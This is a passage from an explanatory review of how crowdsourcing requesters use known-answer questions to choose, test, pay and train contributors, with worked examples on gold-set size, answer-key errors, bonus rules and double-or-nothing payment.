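Li and Liu tested this method on recorded responses from 31 people who answered general-knowledge questions, 35 who matched terms to Wikipedia pages, and 39 who identified birds in photographs. The method always chose fewer than ten people. These small panels often did as well as or better than panels of as many top scorers as the budget allowed. On the general-knowledge questions, a joint estimate became more accurate as the panel grew to about ten people, then less accurate as weaker people joined.

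As with the simple standard error, a perfect test score gets no penalty for uncertainty. A small panel also has to answer every target question, which is easy with 75 questions but not with a million photographs.

People chosen for their high scores are usually less accurate than those scores suggest. If 31 contributors were all right 80 percent of the time, about three of them would get ten out of ten by chance, and a requester who hired those three would expect almost perfect work. Testing them again with new questions would give a fairer estimate. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which deals with panels of language models that grade answers, divides the human-labelled examples into separate sets for choosing candidates, learning how to combine their judgments, and comparing the combinations, though this leaves fewer examples in each set.

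Past accuracy predicts someone's average accuracy better than it predicts the accuracy of any one answer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their average accuracy in the next, but only at about 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping even weak contributors when the requester wants to know how likely each answer is to be right. The contributors in this study were AI models that picked the better of two answers. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the five most accurate models together were right 79 percent of the time, while the full panel of 38 was right 74 percent of the time. But after Li used known answers to adjust the panels' stated confidence, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five. To reach the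 same quality on another benchmark, the full panel needed 75 known answers and the top five needed more than 300. Li's explanation is that disagreement, even from a weak model, can show that a case is uncertain.

But these results look too good. After the adjustment, the full panel's score on JudgeBench corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98 percent, although its votes were right only 74 percent of the time. Adjusting confidence cannot normally add that much information. This could happen if the data nearly always recorded the right answer with the same code, because the adjustment could then learn the code without using the votes.

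If a requester knows exactly how reliable each contributor is, keeping everyone never hurts, because the requester can give any answer zero weight. Li and Liu accept this, but they recommend small panels because a requester with ten known-answer questions does not know each contributor's reliability exactly.

### Testing doubtful contributors more

The square-root rule gives every worker the same number of known-answer questions, whereas the controller that Bragg and colleagues designed adjusts the number for each worker. To do this well, it has to learn how common skilled workers are and how often workers become careless. It therefore started each simulated job with known-answer questions as a fixed 20 percent of the questions, and switched to its own policy as it gathered data.

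In the simulations, the controller's advantage over a flat 20 percent tended to be greater when skilled workers were rarer and when the requester demanded higher accuracy. On the recorded Mechanical Turk answers, once the controller had switched to its own policy, it dismissed more workers and gave each one fewer target questions, but it did not test them more on average. It gained the most on a dataset where some inaccurate workers had answered a very large number of questions.

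Finding good contributors is much less useful if they do not stay. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied a requester who must accept whoever arrives and cannot hire the same person again. They proved that, for the least favourable mix of contributors, choosing each newcomer's questions based on earlier answers reduces the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor.

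Suppose 30 percent of contributors always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and the rest guess at random. Even a requester who knew who was guessing would need 11 answers per question to bring the error rate below 1 percent, because with fewer answers too many questions would go only to guessers. If the requester could keep the good contributors and give them all the work, one answer per question would be enough.

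People can also be good at one kind of work and bad at another. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) describes research in which adapting assignments to earlier results helped when both the workers and the tasks were diverse. Kang and Tay worked out how many known-answer questions to use in each category of task in *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities* (2018). They treated this as a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The requester can see how good an answer is only on known-answer questions, which produce no useful work.

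When one contributor answers everything, the requester can also adapt which known-answer questions to ask. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) considered how to estimate the true share of correct answers when a language model marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Suppose the model accepts 90 percent of correct answers, 30 percent of incorrect ones, and half of a very large batch overall, so the true share of correct answers is one-third. By their formula, the requester needs about 880 known answers for a 95 percent confidence interval ten percentage points wide if half of the known answers are correct and half incorrect. If three-quarters are incorrect, about 700 are enough, because the model's mistakes on incorrect answers cause most of the uncertainty. The requester can find the right mix by starting with about ten of each kind.

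Most of these studies used simulations or recorded answers, but Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested people as they drew boxes around faces in photographs. Testing both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone. The contributors saw their test results, so some of the improvement may have come from this feedback.

### What the rules assume

The square-root rule treats a test only as a measurement and assumes that contributors answer honestly, with the same bias and noise on every question, so nine tests at the start of the job are as good as nine spread throughout it. Bragg and colleagues don't assume that contributors work steadily, but they too assume that nobody can recognise the tests.

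If contributors recognise the tests and take more care over them, asking more known-answer questions does not remove the resulting error. In the price example with nine known-answer questions, the typical error is $1.10. Suppose everyone guesses $3 lower on target questions than on tests, because they look up prices only when they think they are being tested. Corrected prices are then $3 too low on average, and the typical error rises to about $3.20. Adding tests or contributors cannot bring it below $3.

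The rule also gives only the number of known-answer questions each contributor should answer. The gold set usually has to be larger, because if everyone gets the same nine, contributors can compare notes and work out which questions are tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out this danger in their survey of task assignment, for large batches with few known-answer questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends a gold set of a few tens to a hundred questions. The requester can then draw a different nine for each contributor, but has to pay for making the whole set, a cost the square-root rule leaves out.

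## Choosing the questions and what they cost

Before a job starts, the requester has to decide which questions go into the gold set and find someone to answer them. Checco and colleagues list five properties that a gold set should have, which they take from a 2011 paper by Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues at CrowdFlower. Each property has a reason behind it, and each is hard to combine with at least one of the others:

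| Property | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Expert answers cost money, and so do contributors' answers to solved questions | A small set soon repeats itself |
| Little repetition | Contributors recognise questions that keep coming up | Requires a larger set |
| One clear answer | Anyone who disagrees with the key is wrong | Ordinary work includes doubtful cases |
| Right answers spread evenly over the options | Nobody can pass by always giving the same answer | In ordinary work one answer is often far more common |
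| Similar to the ordinary questions | People treat both in the same way | Clear, evenly spread questions are not typical ones |

Checco and colleagues point out that keeping the gold set small conflicts with everything else on the list. Suppose 1,000 contributors each answer nine known-answer questions. With a gold set of 50, each of these questions comes up 180 times, while a target question may come up three or five times. A gold set of 500 reduces the 180 to 18, but an expert has to answer ten times as many questions. A requester can solve this problem by spending more money. However, a requester who wants clear gold questions with evenly distributed answers has to accept a gold set that differs from the rest of the job, because spending more does not give the ordinary questions those properties.

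### What the answers cost

Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012), in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, compared the cost of expert and crowd answers. An expert employee of the UK National Archives and a crowd on Mechanical Turk judged the same search results from the archive's website. The expert took just over three hours and cost $106. The crowd workers spent 45 hours in total, made about ten sets of judgments for each list of results, and cost $43. The expert therefore cost about $1.10 per list and each crowd worker about 4.5 cents per list, a ratio of about 25 to 1.

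Checco and colleagues used this study to estimate the cost of a larger gold set. They assumed that crowd workers earn the minimum wage and that an expert costs a little over four times as much. On that basis, they concluded that raising the share of known-answer questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the crowdsourcing cost.

They do not show how they calculated the 54 percent, and the result depends heavily on how many people answer each question. In a job of 1,000 questions, the change means 80 more expert answers. If an expert takes as long per question as a crowd worker and earns four times as much, those 80 answers cost the same as 320 crowd answers. This adds 32 percent to the cost if one person answers each question, but only 6 percent if five people do. At the prices in the archive study, where an expert answer cost 25 times as much as a crowd answer, the increase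 with five people per question would be 40 percent. The 54 percent is best treated as one example, which a requester can recalculate with its own wages.

The requester also pays contributors for answering questions that add no data. If known-answer questions make up 10 to 30 percent of the work, the range that Bragg and colleagues describe as typical, each useful answer costs 11 to 43 percent more. Known-answer questions make up a much larger share of the work for people who leave early. Someone who takes a paid quiz of ten known-answer questions and then does one page, with one known-answer question and nine target questions, has answered 20 questions, 11 of which add no data.

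Many teams lack the money, time or other resources to use experts regularly. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and seven described such limits.

### Making new questions from solved ones

Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, a cheaper way to enlarge the gold set. The requester starts with questions that already have trusted answers and looks at the mistakes contributors commonly make. A program then alters the questions to introduce errors of those kinds. Because the errors were chosen in advance, the requester knows the right answer to each new question without asking an expert again.

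Suppose contributors have to check whether a web address belongs to a particular business, and the requester has 50 listings that it knows to be correct. A program could replace each web address with that of a business of the same name in another city, a directory page that only mentions the business, or a competitor in the same street. The 50 listings then provide 150 questions with the answer "no", in addition to the 50 originals with the answer "yes". Mistakes on these questions can also show what a contributor is overlooking. For example, a contributor who accepts the website of the business in another city is probably checking the name but not the street address.

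The method tests only for errors the requester thought of, so a contributor who catches all of those may still miss others. An altered question can also be correct by accident, for instance if the two businesses with the same name are branches of one firm and share a website. Checco and colleagues add that programmatic questions need careful design, which raises the initial cost again.

Creating known-answer questions by inserting errors does not suit some jobs. If contributors have to name the bird in a photograph, a program can show them a wrong name and ask whether it is right, but recognising a wrong name is easier than supplying the right one.

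### Lopsided answers

If a program makes three altered questions from every correct one and the requester uses all four, the right answer is "no" three-quarters of the time, and contributors may notice. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested how the mix of answers in a gold set affects the work. Mechanical Turk workers judged how well products fitted a shopper's search. "Matching" meant the product the shopper most likely wanted, and "not matching" meant a related product, such as a phone case for someone searching for the phone. Two other labels, for spam and off-topic results, were rare. "Not matching" was the right answer to 83 percent of the ordinary questions.

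The researchers randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the job. The versions differed only in their known-answer questions, and the share whose answer was "not matching" ranged from 8 to 84 percent. Each worker began with 20 known-answer questions and then got five more for every 20 ordinary ones. After each mistake, the system showed the right answer and the reason for it.

Individual workers were most accurate, at 79 percent, when the gold set had nearly the same mix of "matching" and "not matching" answers as the ordinary questions. But when the researchers combined five workers' answers by majority vote, a gold set with almost equal numbers of the two answers gave the best result, 87.7 percent, compared with 85 percent for the set with nearly the ordinary mix. Answering "not matching" every time would have given 82.7 percent.

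Le and colleagues think that workers notice when one answer dominates and then tend to miss the exceptions. This would explain why the results for individual workers differed from those for majority votes. A worker who chooses "not matching" whenever in doubt is usually right, but if all the workers do so, they get the same products wrong, and a majority vote cannot correct the errors.

The evidence is weak, though. The percentages are consistent with a test of 600 products, which would make the gap between 87.7 and 85 percent only 16 products. In one of these versions 25 workers passed the training, and in the other 17 did. Some of these workers may have done earlier runs of the task, in which about 80 percent of the answers were "matching".

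A firmer reason for using an even gold set is that someone who always answers "not matching" would fail it at a pass mark of 70 percent. They would score only 47 percent, compared with 84 percent on the most lopsided of the five sets.

However, the raw score on an even set does not estimate accuracy on the ordinary work. Suppose a contributor correctly labels 90 percent of matching products and 70 percent of the others. The contributor will score 80 percent on an even set, but only 73 percent of their answers will be right in a job where 83 percent of the products do not match. The requester can correct for this with a confusion matrix, weighting the accuracy for each answer by how common that answer is in the job.

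### Questions on which people disagree

Using known-answer questions assumes that each one has a right answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that true labels often do not exist when people choose the better of two answers from a language model. One person may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, object to the idea of a single true label because it treats disagreement as noise, when the disagreement may be information worth keeping.

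*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* acknowledges that people's judgments differ and looks for pairs on which they differ very little. Close calls reveal little about an annotator's effort. The paper's examples of close calls include two reasonable accounts of the history of the bed.

A pair with a moderate majority is not much better for detecting random guessers. If 70 percent of careful people prefer the first answer, a careful person chooses the second 30 percent of the time and a random guesser chooses it 50 percent of the time, so the guesser is only 1.7 times as likely to choose it. If 99 percent of careful people prefer the first answer, a guesser is 50 times as likely as a careful person to choose the second.

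To find such pairs cheaply, the method uses a reward model, which is a model trained on people's past choices to give each answer a score. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that people prefer the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The certainty of the pair is 2|p − ½|. It is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. A difference of one point gives a probability of 73 percent and a certainty of 0.46, and a difference of five points gives 99.3 percent and 0.99. The requester ranks the pairs by certainty and takes as many as it needs from the top. The researchers suggest that experts then remove any bad candidates.

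The researchers checked the rule on six datasets of recorded preferences. For most of them, the reward model's choices matched more than 90 percent of the recorded ones among the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest. Two other reward models gave similar results.

Two of the six datasets are not good tests of human agreement, because GPT-4 made the ratings in one and the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer from the other. Even at 90 percent agreement, the model and the recorded choice would differ on about five pairs in a gold set of 50, so the experts' check matters.

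### The Prolific experiment

The researchers then tried the selected questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers, mostly to prompts asking for help with something harmful or illegal, and had to choose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 people, these were the two pairs on which the reward model was most certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an extra sentence telling them which answer to select, which made each one an attention check. Anyone who passed both tests earned a bonus of half the base payment. The paper is mainly about how to set such a bonus, but the experiment compared only the two kinds of test.

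| Kind of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, as one would expect, but the sample is too small to confirm this. Each person answered only seven other pairs, so a single mistake lowers their score by 14 points. The difference between the two gaps is 4 points, and chance would typically shift it by about 5, even if each group had split evenly into people who passed and people who failed.

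One of the attention checks was also poor. People were supposed to choose the safer of two answers, but in the version printed in the paper, the extra sentence was an instruction to select an answer explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. Someone who judged the two answers correctly but overlooked that sentence would have failed the check.

The other seven pairs were also unusually clear. The researchers needed right answers to score people against, so they used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90 percent. The experiment therefore shows how well people's performance on clear questions predicts their performance on other clear questions.

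### Clear questions and easy ones

The main objection to choosing questions with certain answers is that they tend to be easy, so a good score on them overstates a contributor's skill on hard questions. Much of the work that requesters pay for is less clear-cut. The objection is stronger when a reward model selects the questions, because requesters least need people for the pairs on which the model's confidence is already high.

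In the National Archives study, Clough and colleagues compared search-engine quality scores based on the crowd's judgments with scores based on the expert's. The scores correlated at 0.77 for searches for a particular page on the weaker of the two engines. For broader requests for information on the better engine, where the results were harder to tell apart, the correlation was 0.32, which could be due to chance. The crowd was almost equally satisfied with both engines, while the expert clearly preferred one. A gold set made up of searches for particular pages would not have revealed most of this weakness in the crowd's judgments.

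Easy questions can also hide differences between contributors. Suppose 70 percent of the target questions are easy and 30 percent are hard. Carla and David are both right on 95 percent of the easy questions, but Carla is right on 85 percent of the hard ones and David on 55 percent. Over the whole job, Carla will be right 92 percent of the time and David 83 percent, but both will score 95 percent on a gold set of easy questions. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed likewise said from experience that a gold set that does not represent the concept being measured will keep missing problems.

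The objection does not hold for every clear question, because a clear question can be hard. A question is clear if well-informed people agree on the answer, and easy if most contributors get it right. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) estimates the two separately for each question from the crowd's responses. Asking whether a photograph shows any sky is a clear and easy question if the photograph plainly shows none. Asking whether a photographed mole is cancerous has a definite answer if a laboratory has tested the mole, but most people looking at the picture will not know it.

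A requester can therefore look for hard questions whose answers come from a source other than expert opinion, such as a laboratory test, a later event or a planted error. Planted errors could work for preference data too. If a requester changes one date in a good answer, the original is better, but a contributor has to check the facts to notice.

Designers of educational tests have long considered difficulty when choosing questions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) gives the example of the ACT, an American college entrance test, whose questions must cover a useful range of difficulty and have high discrimination, meaning that strong test-takers get them right much more often than weak ones. A requester can try out questions on a small group, drop those that everyone gets right, and then report accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. Separate figures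 are more useful than one average if the job's mix of easy and hard items differs from that of the known-answer questions.

None of this helps with pairs on which well-informed people disagree. No answer to such a pair is wrong, so a gold set can show only that a contributor reads carefully and follows the instructions when the case is clear.

### Wrong answers in the key

Another drawback of hard questions is that the person writing the answer key may also get them wrong. In *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018), Mechanical Turk workers decided whether 374 research papers met the criteria for a literature review. For nearly half of the papers that the crowd appeared to have misclassified, either the researchers' own answer was wrong or they were unsure after rereading the abstract. This figure covers only papers on which the crowd and the key disagreed,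 so it excludes any mistakes they shared.

The effect on scores is simple to calculate for yes-or-no questions. If a contributor's accuracy is p and a share e of the key is wrong, the contributor agrees with the key with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The second part is needed because a wrong answer matches a wrong key and is marked correct. If one key answer in ten is wrong, someone who is right 80 percent of the time has an expected score of 74 percent. On a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of seven, this contributor's chance of failing rises from 12 to 25 percent. Someone who flips a coin still has an expected score of 50 percent and passes as often as before, so the errors hurt only the contributors the requester wants to keep.

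Errors in the answer key matter even more when the rules are strict. Under the one-mistake rule in the image study by Kaskov and colleagues, if 1 percent of the answers in the key had been wrong, a person who never made a mistake would have had an 18 percent chance of being blocked within 20 tests.

Contributors can lose a lot of work this way. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, used a gold set of about 400 texts, 5 percent of the collection, with answers written by one of the authors. Annotators whose trust score fell below 70 percent lost all their submitted work. On a subject such as propaganda, a second expert would probably have disagreed with some of the answers, and an annotator who agreed with that expert would have lost points.

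Harvey and colleagues distinguish several reasons why an answer may differ from the key. The contributor may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may have been too vague, the data may not have contained enough information, or the answer may depend on personal values. The contributor may also be the wrong kind of source, such as a language model in a study of human preferences. Retraining or removing people does not fix vague instructions or missing information. According to Harvey and colleagues, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025) found managers who treated widespread disagreement as contributors' error and refused to pay many of them, although so much disagreement more likely pointed to a fault in the questions.

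One way to improve the answer key is to have two experts answer every question independently and keep only the questions they agree on. If each expert is wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 9.5 percent, and only about 0.3 percent of the remaining answers are wrong. Real experts often get the same questions wrong, so the improvement is usually smaller. The second expert also doubles the cost of expert labor, and the discarded questions are likely to be the hard ones, which makes the gold set easier again.

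Contributors' answers are a cheaper way to check the answer key. Suppose 20 people who are right 90 percent of the time answer a yes-or-no question. About two of them will miss it if the key is right, and about 18 will if the key is wrong. A requester can identify these people by their scores on the other gold questions, as long as most of the key is correct. Good contributors may also miss a question because it misleads nearly everyone, so an expert still has to reread each suspicious question before the requester changes the answer. Few questions should need this review, and the requester can do the whole check in a trial run, before anyone loses pay or access to the job because of a bad question.

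## Using known answers to pay and train contributors

A contributor whose pay depends on passing a test has a reason to do only well enough to pass. Under Figure Eight's default pass mark of 70 percent, someone capable of 95 percent accuracy earns no more per page than someone who gets 80 percent, and can save time by working less carefully. The score therefore partly reflects the payment rule, and a requester who changes the rule may also change the accuracy they are trying to measure.

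### A bonus for passing

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark, and the annotator then chooses a level of effort. The company sees n test answers but not the effort itself, and it pays the bonus if the effort level that best explains those answers is above the pass mark. With right-or-wrong questions, the annotator earns the bonus by getting enough of them right.

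Extra effort raises the annotator's chance of passing a lot near the pass mark but hardly at all far above it. The annotator therefore does best somewhat above the mark, at the point where the added chance of a bonus stops being worth the extra effort.

Suppose the bonus is worth $10 to an annotator, each additional percentage point of accuracy costs 10 cents' worth of effort, and the pass mark is 80 percent.

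| Test questions | Right answers required | Annotator's best accuracy | Chance of failing | Chance of failing at 91% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 91% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 80 | 87% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 320 | 85% | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion |

The last column shows the prediction of ordinary testing theory, which treats accuracy as fixed. Under that assumption, the chance of failing falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But a longer test also makes luck less important, so the annotator needs a smaller safety margin and reduces their effort, which lowers their accuracy towards the pass mark. The margin shrinks almost as fast as the score's standard error, so in the example, the margin measured in standard errors grows only from 2.0 to 2.5 between 25 and 400 questions. If accuracy had stayed at 91 percent, it would have grown to almost 8 standard errors.

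The company can get 91 percent accuracy on the longer test by raising the pass mark to about 350 out of 400. The annotator then fails about 0.5 percent of the time, which is about a quarter of the failure rate on the shorter test, although the longer test has sixteen times as many questions.

The paper proves this pattern for a broad class of tests. A company can choose a pass mark and bonus that produce the effort it wants, and the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In some cases, no pass-or-fail bonus that produces the same effort can do better.

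### Why the uncertainty costs money

The result matters because the model assumes that annotators are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble with the same average payout. An annotator who might lose a bonus through bad luck will want higher average pay before accepting the job. If the company could see effort directly, it could avoid this extra cost by paying a fixed wage for an agreed amount of effort.

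*How Humans Help LLMs* shows that one test question would be enough to motivate annotators who care only about average pay. In its example, the company could pay $10 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so each additional percentage point of accuracy would raise average pay by 10 cents. However, the company might have to charge people who got the question wrong, which crowdsourcing platforms do not allow.

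The theorem also assumes that each increase in effort is at least as burdensome for the annotator as the one before, that the company gains less and less from further improvements in quality, and that pay has a lower and an upper limit. Annotators must put the same effort into test questions as into the rest of the work. To set the pass mark, the company also has to know how annotators value money and effort, which few companies do.

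Another assumption is that annotators can adjust their effort by any amount. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) studied a model with only a few effort levels, where a pass-or-fail bonus does improve exponentially. If people can only be careful or careless, and the pass mark is between the two, they can't save just a little effort. Continuous effort seems more realistic for labelling, where someone can always read a little faster.

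These results describe what happens as tests get longer, so they do not determine what bonus to offer after 20 questions. The Prolific experiment did not test them, because it offered everyone the same bonus.

### Paying in proportion to the score

With a pass mark, one or two answers can decide whether a contributor near the threshold receives a large payment. The company can instead pay a little more for every correct test answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that with this payment rule, the cost of not seeing contributors' effort falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test questions, and that no payment rule can make it fall faster.

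In the example, the company could pay an extra 10 cents for each percentage point scored on the test. Suppose the annotator values the effort of gaining each point at slightly less than 10 cents below 91 percent accuracy and slightly more above it, and so aims for 91 percent. With 25 questions, the standard deviation of their pay is 57 cents, compared with $1.39 under the $10 bonus. With 400 questions, it is 14 cents, compared with 67 cents for a bonus with the higher pass mark.

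*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* points out that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over quality than proportional pay does, because annotators who want the bonus have to stay above the mark. With proportional pay, quality depends on how each person weighs money against effort, and someone who finds the work tiring may settle for a low score and low pay.

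Both rules work less well when the test questions are close calls, because the answers reveal little about effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that a company that bases pay on such questions needs many more of them to reduce the risk in people's pay by the same amount.

### Double or nothing

Both of these rules reward right answers, but neither rewards leaving a question blank, so a contributor who does not know the answer might as well guess. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents a payment rule for jobs in which people can skip questions.

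In a simple example, a job contains three known-answer questions in random positions, and pay starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to one of these questions doubles the pay, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. The most anyone can earn is 80 cents.

A contributor who is 60 percent sure of an answer has a 60 percent chance of doubling their pay and a 40 percent chance of losing it, so answering leaves them with an average of 1.2 times their current pay. If they skip, their pay stays the same. At 40 percent confidence, answering leaves them with an average of 0.8 times their current pay, so they should skip. The comparison is the same whatever they have already earned, and they can make it for every question without knowing which ones are tests.

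Suppose someone is 90, 60 and 40 percent sure of their answers to the three known-answer questions:

| Questions answered | Average pay | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 cents | 0% |
| The 90% one | 18.0 cents | 10% |
| The 90% and 60% ones | 21.6 cents | 46% |
| All three | 17.3 cents | 78% |

The requester can choose a different confidence threshold, T, by multiplying pay by 1/T for each correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, the threshold should be above one half, because people are always at least 50 percent sure of the answer they think more likely. In an experiment where workers judged whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, Shah and Zhou multiplied pay by 1.5, which sets the threshold at two-thirds. A worker who was 60 percent sure should have skipped the question, because answering would have left them with 0.9 times their pay on average.

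### Why one mistake cancels everything

Shah and Zhou proved that the severe penalty for one mistake follows from two modest requirements. The rule must make it best for contributors to answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below. It must also give the minimum payment, which is zero here, to anyone who gets every known-answer question they attempt wrong.

Suppose there are two known-answer questions. Someone who gets the first wrong and skips the second has no correct answers among those attempted, so they get nothing. If their confidence in an answer to the second is exactly at the threshold, answering must give the same average pay as skipping, which is zero. Pay cannot be negative, so it must be zero even if the second answer is right. The same argument extends to any number of questions, and it leaves double or nothing, with the multiplier set by the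 threshold, as the only possible rule.

No other rule that leads people to answer and skip correctly pays random guessers less. In the three-question example, someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions earns 10 cents on average. If the requester instead paid for each question separately, with half as much for a skip as for a right answer, the guesser would average 40 cents. But the requester has to pay something to people who skip everything, because otherwise someone who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing.

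Careful workers can also lose their whole bonus. In one of Shah and Zhou's experiments, workers identified dog breeds in 85 photographs, seven of which had known answers that affected the bonus. The bonus started at 0.78 cents and could be doubled repeatedly, up to about $1. A worker who answered every question and was right 95 percent of the time would have had a 30 percent chance of losing the bonus and getting only the fixed payment of 5 cents. A misplaced click on one of the seven photographs, or a wrong answer in the key, would also have cost the worker the bonus.

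A softer version lets people say how sure they are. In the bridge task, a worker could mark an answer "absolutely sure", which raised the bonus by 50 percent if the answer was right and cancelled it if wrong. Marking it "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40 percent if right and halved it if wrong. With these numbers, a worker should choose "absolutely sure" above 83 percent confidence, choose "moderately sure" between 56 and 83 percent, and skip the question below 56 percent.

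The basic rule assumes that people want to maximise their average pay. Shah and Zhou think this is reasonable because crowd workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck even out. A risk-averse person would skip too many questions. If four times as much money is only twice as valuable to someone, they should answer only when they are more than 71 percent sure, although the requester wants answers from anyone who is more than 50 percent sure.

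Shah and Zhou also worked out how to correct for this. In the three-question example, that person's pay would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with every right answer, up to the same 80 cents. The correction makes the payments even more unequal, and the requester has to know how the person values money. People also have to judge well how likely they are to be right. Someone who feels 60 percent sure but is right only 45 percent of the time will answer when the requester would rather they skipped.

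### What happened on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou ran nine tasks on Mechanical Turk in 2013, including recognising flags, reading number plates and transcribing speech. Each task had three groups of 35 workers, giving 945 completed jobs in total. The first group earned a fixed amount per correct known answer and could not skip questions. The second worked under double or nothing, or a version with a different multiplier, and the third used the confidence levels.

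Workers who could skip questions or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and in most tasks their work cost the same or less. Skipping also leaves fewer answers, so fewer errors alone do not show that the data was more useful. To test this, the researchers combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most comparisons, the version with skipping had a lower error rate than the ordinary one, and in many it was at most half as high.

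The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule, because the comparison group had no "I'm not sure" button, and the button might have helped under any reasonable way of paying. To isolate the rule's effect, a requester would have to give everyone the button and vary only the pay. Shah and Zhou called the experiments preliminary. They did not expect people to master the rule in a few minutes for a few cents, and they did not expect moderately different amounts to change the results much.

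When contributors can skip questions, their score on known-answer questions measures their accuracy only on the questions they choose to answer. Someone who answers only the easy half of a gold set may get 98 percent right, but the requester cannot conclude that they would do as well on questions they would normally skip. A question that many people skip is probably hard and may need an expert.

### Known answers as lessons

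Workers in these experiments learned how the bonus worked before they started, but people cannot learn how to do a task from a pay rule. A requester can also use known-answer questions to train contributors, by showing them the right answer after they respond.

Hettiachchi and colleagues compared this kind of feedback with other common ways of improving quality. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. To score a box, the researchers divided the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored zero. Quality fell as the number of faces in a photograph rose.

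In the ordinary version, workers earned 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. The version with feedback included one known-answer photograph for every four ordinary ones, at points workers could not predict. After submitting each known-answer photograph, they saw the correct boxes beside their own, a score for each box, and the number of faces they had missed. The system also warned them that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, although the researchers did not block anyone at this stage.

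| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 73.7 |
| Known-answer photographs with feedback | 75.5 |
| Small batches of faces, which other workers had marked | 71.7 |
| Small batches of faces, marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Small base payment, then a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Several workers in turn adding to the same photograph | 55.6 |

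Feedback was the only method that raised quality. The gain was small, at 1.8 points, and workers did not take longer on average. The statistical tests compared individual responses, although only 24 people produced all the responses in the ordinary version. Some of the gain could therefore come from differences between the workers who did each version.

The version that paid a bonus for each correct face scored 14 points below the ordinary version, even though its pay was close to the proportional pay that does best in theory. The advertised payment was only 4 cents per photograph, and workers had to trust that they would receive the bonus. The researchers suspect that many were unwilling to do the additional work without a guarantee. The theory assumes that workers believe the offer, which is a strong assumption when they do not know the requester.

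The researchers then tried other ways of using the feedback. Putting all the tests at the start gave an average of 75.5, the same as spreading them out, but quality declined as people went on working. The best schedule combined early and regular tests. It raised the average only to 75.7, but someone who completed 100 photographs would have seen 11 tests instead of the 20 needed with regular testing alone. Replacing the warning with a bonus for accurate work gave an average of 74.7, not significantly different from the result with the warning.

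The largest improvement came from a version that combined several changes. A banner showed workers their current accuracy and the bonus level it had earned them. Workers who failed a test immediately got another, and those who failed three in a row were blocked if their average was also too low. This version scored 79.3, which was 5.6 points more than the ordinary one, and most of the gain came on photographs with many faces.

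Some of that gain may have come from losing weak workers rather than teaching them. Many people left the versions with feedback after a few photographs, and the final version could also remove people. The experiment changed the banner, bonuses, extra tests and blocking together, so their separate effects are unknown. All the workers had already qualified for this kind of task, and beginners might have more to learn from the feedback.

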